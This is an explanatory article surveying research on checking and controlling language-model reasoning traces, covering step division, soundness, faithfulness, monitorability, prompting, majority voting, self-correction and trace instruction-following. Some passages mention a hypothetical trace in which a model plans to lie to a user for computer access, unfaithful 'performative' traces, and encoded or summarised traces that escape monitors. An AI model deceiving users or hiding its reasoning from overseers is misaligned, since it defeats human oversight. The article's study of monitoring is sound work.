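# Controlling and checking the reasoning steps of language models

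## Steps, and what it means to check or control them

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Many recent ones write out their working, often thousands of words of it, before they answer a question. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. This working is called a *trace* or chain of thought, and a model trained to write long traces is called a *reasoning model*. Developers and users want to control traces, which means deciding their length, form and content. They also want to check traces, which means establishing that the individual *steps* are correct and that the answer came from them.

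The simplest reason to check reasoning steps is to catch mistakes. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that a correct answer is weak evidence of correct reasoning, because a model can also get there by recalling a memorised question or exploiting a quirk of the test. And if someone teaches from the steps or lets software act on them, one false step can do damage even when the final answer is correct.

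Steps matter even more when there is no answer key. A program can compare an arithmetic answer with the known solution, but Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that open-ended questions and long computer tasks may have several good outcomes, and that human checking takes more work as traces get longer. Answer keys can also be wrong. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, and judged the official answer to 16 of them wrong or unphysical.

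Reasoning steps can also be checked for oversight. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical trace in which a model writes that it will lie to a user to get full access to the user's computer. A person or a second model reading that trace could raise the alarm.

### How a model produces a trace

A model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Sampling* means picking at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce a different trace each time. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. At zero, it always picks the most likely one.

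A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, however hard the question. Nwadike and colleagues use results from complexity theory to argue that a single pass cannot, in general, carry out a search whose length depends on the problem. Writing down intermediate results avoids this limit, because the model computes each new token from all the text so far. A trace can therefore be working memory as well as explanation, though a particular answer may not have needed it.

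Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a vast body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example of what a model does after only this first stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the untuned Llama 3.1 405B answers George W. Bush and then goes on to governors, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. *Supervised fine-tuning* continues the same next-token training on chosen examples of questions with good responses, and the model learns to imitate those responses, including any worked steps they contain.

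In *reinforcement learning*, the model samples its own responses instead of copying given ones, a person or a program scores them, and an update makes the tokens of the high-scoring responses more likely. The score is called the *reward*. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer, while a *process reward* depends on the individual steps.

A *rollout* is one complete attempt sampled from the model, starting from either the bare problem or a partial trace. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, a question *q* has *G* rollouts, each a pair (*z*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) of trace and answer. A *verifier* judges a rollout or a single step of it, and may be another trained model or an ordinary program. The simplest way to use a verifier is *best-of-N* sampling, which draws *N* rollouts and keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model, but developers can also train on the selected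 rollouts. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes collecting 2,048 responses by best-of-32 sampling and using them for fine-tuning.

### Where one step ends and the next begins

Researchers have to decide how to divide a trace into steps. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, note that definitions of a step vary with the model, the problem and the purpose of the research. They divide the output *y* mechanically, by choosing a delimiter and finding the positions *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on where it occurs. Step *i* is the text from *r*ᵢ₋₁ to *r*ᵢ.

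The usual delimiter is a blank line. It takes little compute to find, but it can fall in the middle of a piece of code, a multi-line derivation or a list of cases, so *Reasoning Jury* (2026) accepts a blank line as a boundary only after the end of a sentence. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) had three language models vote on whether the thought changed at 200 blank lines in each of two collections of traces. They found a real change at 33.5% and 28.0% of the blank lines, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% of comparison points inside a step. Steps cut this way therefore seldom mix two thoughts, but about two thirds of the cuts fall where the same thought continues.

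A finer method, used in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026), has a language model place the boundary markers without changing the wording. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides the text at sentences and sometimes within them. It splits "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" into two steps because the first half calculates and the second half plans. Divided this way, the reasoning model QwQ-32B's output averaged about 456 steps on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Any figure "per step" therefore depends on how the reasoning is divided.

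Another option is to ask the model to number its steps as it writes, as Yeadon and colleagues did. Even then, people disagree about where a trace goes wrong. In the study's pilot, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error.

### One sum, three traces

Ana buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each and pays with a 20-dollar note. How much change does she get? Suppose a model produces one of the following traces and then answers 8.

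| Trace | Steps | Where the answer came from | Sound | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 3 = 12, then 20 − 12 = 8 | The steps | Yes | Yes |
| B | 4 × 3 = 14, then 20 − 14 = 8 | The steps | No | Yes |
| C | 4 × 3 = 12, then 20 − 12 = 8 | Elsewhere: the model would have answered 8 whatever it wrote | Yes | No |

A trace is **sound** if every step is true and follows from the problem and the earlier steps. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, give a formal version. The problem supplies base claims *C*₁, …, *C*ₙ, which they take as given, and the model adds derived claims *C*ₙ₊₁, …, *C*ₙ₊ₘ. Let *E*(*P*, *H*) be the probability that premises *P* entail claim *H*. The chain is sound in the strict sense when

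*E*((*C*₁, …, *C*ₙ₊ₖ₋₁), *C*ₙ₊ₖ) = 1 for every *k* from 1 to *m*.

A step can fail in several ways. It can be ungrounded, as when the model miscopies the problem and starts from 5 pens. It can be invalid, like 4 × 3 = 14. It can also carry an earlier error forward through correct logic. After the false total of 14, for example, the line 20 − 14 = 6 would be correct subtraction but give the wrong result. In Trace B, the second line is a new mistake that happens to undo the first.

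Cases like B occur, but they were rare in the one sample that bears on them directly. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from three frontier models. Of these, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer with a false step somewhere. In 22 of the 24, the conclusion did not depend on the false step, because the model had repaired it or made it while exploring, it concerned a side issue, or the answer was robust to it. The other two are counterparts of trace B. In one, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency moves up or down when a mute goes on the bridge. The model answered "down" because an *amplitude* decreases, which is the wrong quantity. The frequency does go down, but for a different reason.

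Two in 237 is a small share, but comparing answers would miss such cases however common they were. On the same data, a rule that flags a trace exactly when its final answer is wrong reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.888 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) but catches none of the 24, because their final answers are correct.

Soundness is a strict standard for a long trace. Suppose a model writes 4 × 3 = 14, corrects this to 12, and then computes 20 − 12 = 8. The false step makes the trace unsound, but the trace still contains a sound argument for the answer. Reasoning models often make and correct errors like this, and Lee and colleagues found that most of the erroneous steps in the models' traces aren't used to derive the final answer. A verifier that rejects a trace at its first false step will therefore reject many successful traces.

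A trace is **faithful** if its stated steps are the ones the answer depended on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguished this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Trace C is a small example. Its text is identical to that of trace A, so no reader can tell the two apart. One can separate them by changing the first result from 12 to 13 and letting the model continue. Under A it should now arrive at 7, while under C it still answers 8. Trace B shows that faithfulness and soundness are independent, since its answer did depend on its bad arithmetic.

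Real models sometimes produce something close to trace C. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated from the internal activity of nine models how strongly each already favoured the right answer at every step, and compared this with whether the text had stated that answer yet. The two agreed on only 61.9% of steps. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often settle on an answer in a single step and then write further steps that leave its probability unchanged. The pattern varies with task difficulty. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found early settling on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and argues that the text tracks the model better on tasks where the answer emerges gradually. These traces are not necessarily pure cases of C, because the steps before the model settled may have helped produce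 the answer. A trace can therefore be faithful up to that point and decorative afterwards.

A trace is **monitorable** if a reader or a second model can tell from it what the model is doing, including misbehaviour. Unlike soundness, this depends on who is reading and what they are looking for. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines monitorability relative to both, requiring that a given class of monitor detect a given property more accurately than a baseline on held-out test cases. If trace A were encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits, it would stay sound and faithful, but a human could not read it. Trace B is unsound, but a reader checking for bad arithmetic can monitor it. A reader cannot tell from trace C whether the model worked the sum out or already had the answer.

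Emmons and colleagues measure two components of monitorability, each on a scale from 0 to 4. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the text, and *coverage* is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Legibility does not depend on correctness, so being incorrect would not lower trace B's legibility score.

Even a well-informed reader may miss errors in a legible trace. Li, Ma and colleagues gave a jury of three language models some computer code, another model's analysis of the code's security holes, that model's final answer and the reference answer. The jury's exact accuracy was 0.42, lower than the 0.53 it would have scored by calling every analysis correct. In one case the jury missed a visible mistake in the analysis, which claimed that hidden null characters would make the program overrun its memory, although all the functions involved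 stop at the same null character.

Belkhiter and colleagues observe that many closed models, including OpenAI's o3, show summaries of their reasoning traces instead of the raw text. A summary can omit hesitations and reversals that would help a monitor, and it can look more coherent than the original, so checking the summary is not the same as checking the trace.

### Control of form and control of content

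*Control* here means a user's or developer's ability to decide the form, length or content of the steps. Form covers layout, language and the number of steps, and length is grouped with it. Content covers what the steps assert and which method they follow.

Control of form and control of content differ in how easily anyone can tell whether the control worked. If the instruction is to write "two numbered lines, one equation in each", a short program can confirm that the model followed it. Traces A, B and C all meet this requirement. They also meet a requirement about content, that the total cost come first and the change second. But if the instruction is that the equations be *true*, only a check of each equation can confirm that the model followed it, so control of content has become verification. Control of form still helps with verification, because numbered lines give a verifier something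 definite to judge.

Several approaches try to secure good steps, and they intervene at different points:

- **Prompting** asks for the working in the question itself, sometimes with a solved example, and leaves the model unchanged.
- **Training on final answers** rewards any trace that ends in 8, so A, B and C all earn the same.
- **Training on individual steps** rewards each line separately, usually by the scores of a second model known as a *process reward model* (PRM), and a good one would mark trace B down at 4 × 3 = 14.
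- **Checking by program** hands the steps to software, from a calculator up to Lean, a proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step is formally valid.
- **Searching among partial solutions** grows several unfinished traces at once and extends the ones that a verifier rates most promising.

Scoring whether a step is promising is different from scoring whether it is true. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, treats a step's *utility*, its contribution to reaching the correct answer, as a separate criterion. In calculating Ana's change, for example, the step 4 + 3 = 7 is true but doesn't help reach the answer.

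## Prompting for step-by-step reasoning

A *prompt* is the text that a user or developer gives a model to continue. Changing the prompt can change the whole trace without any training. Earlier researchers had obtained worked steps by training models on large collections of written solutions, which are expensive to produce. In 2022, researchers found that they could get much of the same effect by putting a few examples in the prompt, and later by adding just a single sentence.

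### Worked examples, a bare request and sub-questions

*Few-shot* prompting puts a few solved examples before the question. Ordinarily, each example is a question followed by its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the reasoning steps between the two. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The ordinary version gives only the answer, 11, while theirs first shows that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. After eight examples like this, a model tends to write out the steps for the new question before answering it.

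On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems like Ana's, the eight examples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 17.9% to about 57%. PaLM 540B has 540 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more benefited. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and were less accurate than when they answered directly.

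Wei and colleagues also tested why writing out the steps helped. When they replaced the steps with a row of dots, accuracy was about the same as with no steps, which suggests that the benefit didn't come only from the extra calculation that extra tokens allow. Accuracy was also about the same as with no steps when the examples in the prompt put the steps after the answer. This second result suggests that these models were using the steps to reach their answers, at least on average over a benchmark, but it can't settle whether any particular trace was faithful.

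*Zero-shot* prompting uses no examples. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, and the model wrote a trace. A second prompt contained the question, the trace and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completed. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Prompting with eight worked examples, which someone has to write, reached 48.7%.

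Accuracy depended heavily on the prompt's exact wording. On MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems, the same model scored 78.7% with "Let's think step by step", 57.5% with "Let's think", and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!", slightly below the 17.7% it scored with no added text. Few-shot prompts were also sensitive to the choice of worked examples. The model scored 88.2% on MultiArith with arithmetic examples, but only 27.0% with examples from a multiple-choice test of common sense. Asking for steps did not improve accuracy on the common-sense test.

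A prompt can also split the problem into sub-questions. One of the wordings that Kojima and colleagues tried, "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", reached 72.2% on MultiArith, so naming the decomposition was no better than asking for steps in general. *Least-to-most prompting*, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the split explicit by breaking a hard problem into simpler ones. For Ana's purchase the first sub-question would be what the pens cost, and the second would be how much is left from 20 dollars once 12 are gone. This gives a reader definite intermediate answers to check, but the prompt doesn't check them, and a wrong total of 14 would go straight into the second sub-question. (Sampling several answers to each sub-question and keeping the most promising would turn the method into tree search.)

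### What these prompts still add

The models of 2022 tended to answer immediately unless a prompt told them to reason first. Many current models write out their reasoning without being asked, and the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reason by default, with no option for users to turn this off any longer. So a model given one of the old prompts would now often have reasoned step by step anyway.

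Worked examples can even do harm. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models from 2024 on GSM8K, using three kinds of prompt: the problem with worked examples drawn at random from the benchmark's training questions, the problem alone, and the problem with "Let's think step by step". One of the models, Mathstral, is specialised for mathematics, while the other two are general-purpose.

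| Model | Worked examples (best result) | Problem alone | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 74.2% | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.6% | 88.6% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.3% | 67.3% | 81.4% |

Pushkin and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Examples show the model that it should reason, but they also make it imitate somebody else's style and layout. A model that already reasons unprompted gets only the distraction. In support of this, Mathstral recovered to 85.5% when the examples were its own earlier solutions. Llama, which often answers first and reasons afterwards, still needed the guidance.

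The case against worked examples is strong for Mathstral and weaker for Qwen. In the paper's text, Qwen's best result with worked examples is 83.4%, but the full results include one of 87.6%, only one point below its score with the problem alone. Both models are also small and were tested on one benchmark. Some apparent reasoning errors in such tests are formatting errors. With one worked example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in a fixed format, but the same solutions scored 86.9% once the researchers asked the model to restate its final answer.

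How much a request for steps adds depends on what one compares it with. The usual comparison is with a prompt that asks for the answer alone. But a model can ignore that and reason in writing anyway, and Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to stop it. Their own study, from November 2026, put each question to each model in three ways:

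- For the **requested** answer, the prompt asked for the final answer without any working.
- For the **forced** answer, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut the reply off after at most 16 more tokens, which leaves almost no room to reason.
- For the **chain-of-thought** answer, the prompt included "Let's think step by step".

Ariel and colleagues ran their main experiment on 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. These had up to 35 billion parameters. They repeated the experiment on six larger models, of up to 675 billion parameters, and on Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, with its built-in reasoning switched off. The questions came from GSM8K, the competition problems of MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. The researchers held back a fourth benchmark,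 HotpotQA, to test their findings. Its questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. They ran every condition under 24 randomly drawn prompt templates, so that no single wording could decide the result.

When asked for only the answer, the models in the panel wrote more than 16 tokens on 43% of GSM8K questions, 43% of MATH-500 questions and 32% of BIG-Bench Hard questions. On GSM8K, the rate ranged from 0% to 100% across models. A stricter prompt, which told the models not to show working "under any circumstances", still produced long answers a third of the time. A language model acting as judge found a reasoning step in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500. Long answers were also much more accurate than forced answers. On the MATH-500 questions that drew long answers, those answers were right 38.0% of the time. The models got only 17.7% of these questions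 right when forced to answer at once, and 46.9% with the chain-of-thought prompt.

Qwen4-Max was the most accurate of the 36 models on both mathematics benchmarks. On 398 MATH-500 questions, chain-of-thought prompting improved on its requested answers by 2.7 percentage points and on its forced answers by 16.0. The gap arises because Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the questions when asked for the answer alone. Let *C*, *R* and *F* be its accuracy with chain-of-thought, requested and forced answers, and let *w* be the share of requested answers that are long. If long answers do as well as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as well as forced answers, then

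*R* = *wC* + (1 − *w*)*F*, and therefore *C* − *R* = (1 − *w*)(*C* − *F*).

With *w* = 0.79 and *C* − *F* = 16.0, this predicts a gain of about 3.4 points over requested answers, close to the 2.7 that Ariel and colleagues measured. The correction did not help on HotpotQA, where many answers are long names, so a long reply is a poor sign of reasoning. The median gain from step-by-step reasoning there was only 0.7 points.

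The 2.7-point figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to add the sentence to a prompt, because the model will mostly reason either way. The 16.0-point figure is closer to how much the written steps improve the model's score, but it isn't exact, because starting a model's reply for it can change its answers in other ways. For instance, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B hardly ever wrote working when asked for the answer alone, yet it scored 50.7% on MATH-500 when its reply was started for it and 36.2% when it was only asked.

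The choice of comparison also changes which models seem to benefit. Switching from requested to forced direct answers reversed which model gained more in 18% to 21% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. It also affects the old claim that larger models gain more. On MATH-500, Ariel and colleagues found that this held in 7 of 8 model series when they compared against requested answers, but in only 4 of 8 against forced ones. Claims about which models benefit from step-by-step prompting are hard to interpret unless researchers report how they got the direct answers.

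### Unchecked steps and early errors

A model may not follow a prompt about how to reason. Ariel and colleagues got long answers even after forbidding all working, and Kojima and colleagues saw a model merely rephrase the question when asked to think step by step. When the model does write steps, the method does not check them. Wei and colleagues list this among their limitations, noting that there is "no guarantee of correct reasoning paths".

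They also read the traces behind 50 correct answers from LaMDA 137B, another Google model. The working was correct in 48 of them, and the other two reached the answer by coincidence, like trace B. This suggests that when that model gets easy arithmetic right, its working is usually right too. It doesn't show that the working is faithful, since a model can also write plausible steps towards an answer it took from a biased hint in the prompt.

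Among 50 wrong answers, 46% had reasoning that was correct except for a small mistake, such as a calculation error or one missing step. One such mistake can make everything after it wrong, because the model computes each later token from text that contains the error.

A model that states a wrong answer first can return to it even after working out the right one. In an example from Pushkin and colleagues, one litre spills from 10 litres of orange drink that is two-thirds water, and the rest is mixed with 15 litres of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. The question is how much water the mixture contains, and the answer is 6 + 9 = 15 litres. Llama began its reply with "16 liters", correctly worked out 6, 9 and 15, then subtracted the spilled litre a second time and, after more confused steps, settled on 16 again. Kojima and colleagues describe a related fault, in which the model reached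 the right answer but kept writing and changed it to a wrong one.

We can't tell from these individual cases how often early errors persist. Recent models do recover from some of them, as in the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues examined.

### Taking a majority vote

One way to reduce the damage from a bad trace is to sample many traces. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed *self-consistency*, which takes the most common final answer among them. Their reasoning was that there are often several correct routes to the right answer, while mistaken routes tend to scatter over different wrong ones. If sample *i* consists of a trace *r*ᵢ and an answer *a*ᵢ, the method chooses the answer *a* that maximises

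Σᵢ 1(*a*ᵢ = *a*),

where the term for each sample is 1 if its answer equals *a* and 0 otherwise. With 40 samples per question, PaLM 540B went from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K. This takes no training and no second model, though it costs 40 times as many attempts and needs answers that a program can match with one another.

The trace *r*ᵢ does not appear in the sum. For Ana's change, traces A, B and C each add one vote for 8, although B contains two false equations and C's steps had no effect on its answer. The vote therefore adds support for a final answer but not for any particular set of steps. Weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to the response didn't improve accuracy. Probabilities adjusted for response length gave no improvement because they were much the same for right and wrong solutions, and accuracy was 74.1%. With unadjusted probabilities, it was 59.9%.

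Voting also fails when the model often repeats the same mistake. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the answer the model produces most often, so if that answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) gives an example in which Weng earns 12 dollars an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, which comes to 10 dollars. A single trace got this right, but five traces answered 10, 12, 12, 12 and 10, so the majority answer was 12.

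Mehta mainly tested whether sampling more traces also makes them more faithful. The study ran GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-v3.2 on 100 GSM8K problems with 1, 5 and 20 traces each. Voting over five traces raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 78% to 90%, the only statistically significant change in accuracy in the study. With 20 traces, its accuracy was 86%. To measure faithfulness, Mehta asked each model for the number alone and counted a trace as faithful if its answer differed from that number. This tests whether the working changed the answer, so a model that gets the same answer with or without working scores zero, even if it used the steps when it wrote them.

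On this measure, GPT-5.2 fell from 0.540 with one trace to 0.510 with five, and Gemini fell from 0.260 to 0.212. DeepSeek rose from 0.440 to 0.476. Claude rose from 0.270 to 0.891 and then fell to 0.661 with 20 traces, while its accuracy dropped from 78% to 74.3%. Mehta attributes Claude's decline to overthinking, in which it abandons correct first impressions as it continues to reason.

That explanation is doubtful. The score is an average over separate traces, all sampled from the same model with the same prompt and temperature, and the number of traces does not affect any individual trace. The average should therefore stay level as the number grows, apart from chance variation. It roughly does for the other three models, but Claude's jump is much too large to be chance, so a measurement error is more likely. An accuracy of 74.3% is also impossible on 100 problems. The starting accuracies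 look odd too, because the median for Ariel and colleagues' small open-weight models on GSM8K was 91.9% with step-by-step prompting. The study is not good evidence that voting makes a model's traces more or less faithful.

### Asking a model to correct itself

A user can also ask the model to review its own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again using that review. When the models had no outside information about whether the first answer was right, accuracy on GSM8K fell for every model tested.

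| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

When asked to review its answers, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the questions. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review, probably because the wrong options are fairly plausible and a request to look for problems pushes the model towards one of them. Huang and colleagues tried several other wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and none improved accuracy.

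Huang and colleagues found that some of the gains earlier studies reported from self-correction came from using the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. With the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, because the model never revised a correct answer. But somebody who has the key doesn't need the model's answer. Using the key also removes the difficult part of self-correction for the model, which is judging which of its answers need changing.

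Other gains came from a poor first prompt. In one task, the model had to write text containing a given set of concepts, and self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. But the request for revision had explained the task more fully than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

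Having several copies of a model criticise one another's answers worked better than taking a single answer but worse than taking a majority vote. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses in all, scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

All these models date from 2023 or earlier. Lee and colleagues observed that current reasoning models often correct themselves in the middle of a trace, so language models can now find some of their own mistakes. But these models were trained to write long traces, and they make the corrections without being asked. Those corrections are not evidence that asking a model to review a finished answer now works, and a model asked to do so still has to judge for itself whether its first answer was right.

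## Controlling the length, form and language of reasoning

A reasoning model writes a trace without being asked, but a user may want the trace to be, for example, in French, under 200 words, or a list that a program can read. Users can ask for this in the prompt or choose an effort setting. Developers can also cut the trace off, add words to it, retrain the model, or change the model's activations while it runs.

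### Asking in the prompt

Asking mostly fails. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, paired 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense with one instruction each about the trace. There were six types of instruction, all of which software can check:

- reason only in a given language, one of seven
- stay under a word limit
- end with a given disclaimer, word for word
- put the reasoning in JSON, a format for structured data
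- use only capital letters
- use no commas

They ran six open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained on its traces, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-235B. For comparison, they also asked the models to write out their reasoning in the final response, under the same instructions. On average, the models followed the instructions in 57.3% of responses but only 15.6% of traces. Qwen3-235B had the highest rates, at 78.7% for responses and 25.0% for traces. No model produced a trace in JSON or in capitals.

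Some of the successes were probably accidental. Kwon and colleagues set the word limits so that about a fifth of GPT-OSS-120B's ordinary traces would have met them. Of the 52 language instructions, 14 asked for English, so a model that always reasoned in English would have followed 27% of them. DeepSeek-R1, however, followed them all.

When Kwon and colleagues told models that their traces had broken the instruction and let them try again, compliance rose by 16.6 points on average but stayed below 45% for every model. Part of the gain came from second traces that were shorter and so met the word limit.

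Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, asked models to begin their reasoning with the sentence "I am a large language model." On 198 graduate-level science questions from the benchmark GPQA, only Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small did so more than half the time, and only by a small margin. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote the sentence in about 90% of cases, but usually at the end of its reasoning. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B tended to put it at the start of the response instead of the reasoning. Models did no better when asked to begin with a more relevant sentence, about verifying their understanding of the question.

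Instructions about which method to use can also fail. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested models that read images on following a path of connected dots. Written tracing instructions, including ones the models had composed themselves, did not determine which method the models used. They usually followed the dots from the start in sparse pictures, but still switched to reconstructing the path from rings and angles in dense ones.

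Kwon and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, because developers reward correct answers at great scale and do little to shape the trace. They tried to fix this by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on traces rewritten to obey instructions. Compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. With more training, compliance reached 44% and accuracy fell to 68%.

Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same gap and a larger trade-off in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*. They took DeepSeek-R1's traces for GSM8K problems and had another model rewrite them to follow instructions about format, style or type of reasoning. One instruction was to write in the voice of Jack Sparrow. Fine-tuning on these traces improved compliance in the trace but reduced it in the answer. So they trained two small sets of additional weights, one for the trace and one for the answer, and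 switched between them when the trace ended. The table gives results before and after training for four of their six models. Compliance is measured on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, and accuracy is measured on mathematics problems that also carry instructions.

| Model | Compliance in trace | Compliance in answer | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% → 65.3% | 84.7% → 79.0% | 40.8% → 21.8% |
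| Qwen3-8B | 39.3% → 76.3% | 87.0% → 86.2% | 41.0% → 22.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.2% → 68.4% | 89.9% → 87.0% | 45.0% → 28.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 41.6% → 46.6% | 91.8% → 65.6% | 40.7% → 25.8% |

This is a serious drawback for most uses, though it may be acceptable for the sake of privacy. An attacker can sometimes trick a model into revealing a hidden trace, so a password in the trace is a risk. Puerto and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to keep passwords and confidential details out of its trace. It kept out 11.8% of these items before the training and 90.0% after it, although none of the training examples concerned privacy.

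Puerto and colleagues think the small training set (1,000 to 3,000 examples) may explain part of the lost accuracy. They avoided reinforcement learning because rewarding or penalising the content of a trace may make the trace less useful for oversight.

These results don't show how well today's flagship models follow instructions about their reasoning. Kwon and colleagues left out closed models because the providers did not release the reasoning traces, and the models that Puerto and colleagues trained have at most 14 billion parameters.

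### Long traces and instructions about the answer

Long reasoning can also make a model worse at following instructions about its final response. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, built a benchmark called MathIF from 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three constraints on the response, such as a word limit, a required keyword or a set number of bullet points. The best of 23 models, Qwen3-14B, satisfied all the constraints on only 50.7% of the problems.

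Fu and colleagues sorted three models' outputs into six groups by trace length and found less compliance in the longer groups. This alone is weak evidence, because harder problems tend to get longer traces and the models also complied less on harder problems. But Fu and colleagues also made a small model reason for longer by blocking two to eight of its attempts to stop, and this steadily lowered its compliance on the same GSM8K problems.

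They then trained that model further with reinforcement learning, using different limits on response length. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, it satisfied all the constraints on 19.1% of the problems and averaged 28.7% on mathematics tests. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, compliance fell to 14.3% and the mathematics average rose to 39.8%. The difference in compliance is only about 20 of the 420 problems.

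Fu and colleagues suggest that a long trace puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. To test this, they repeated the constraint at the end of the trace. Qwen3-32B's full compliance rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The rise in compliance is consistent with their explanation, which doesn't account for the drop in accuracy. The reminder may have diverted the model from the problem.

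Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, found a similar effect when they compared answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. On IFEval, asking for reasoning lowered compliance in 13 of 14 models. Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 90.6% to 90.2%. In the outputs, they saw that reasoning helped with some formatting rules but also led models to add explanations that broke simple ones, such as a ban on commas. One remedy, a classifier that decided for each request whether the model should reason, raised Llama-3-8B's compliance to 69.7%.

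### Effort settings and token budgets

Many services let users choose an *effort* level, such as low or high, instead of describing the reasoning they want. Developers can send the level as a separate value or write it in the prompt. For Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, *Trace as State* (2026) used a recommended instruction that begins "Reasoning effort is set to xhigh" and then tells the model to think carefully and check its assumptions. The effort level influences the length of the trace but does not set an exact length.

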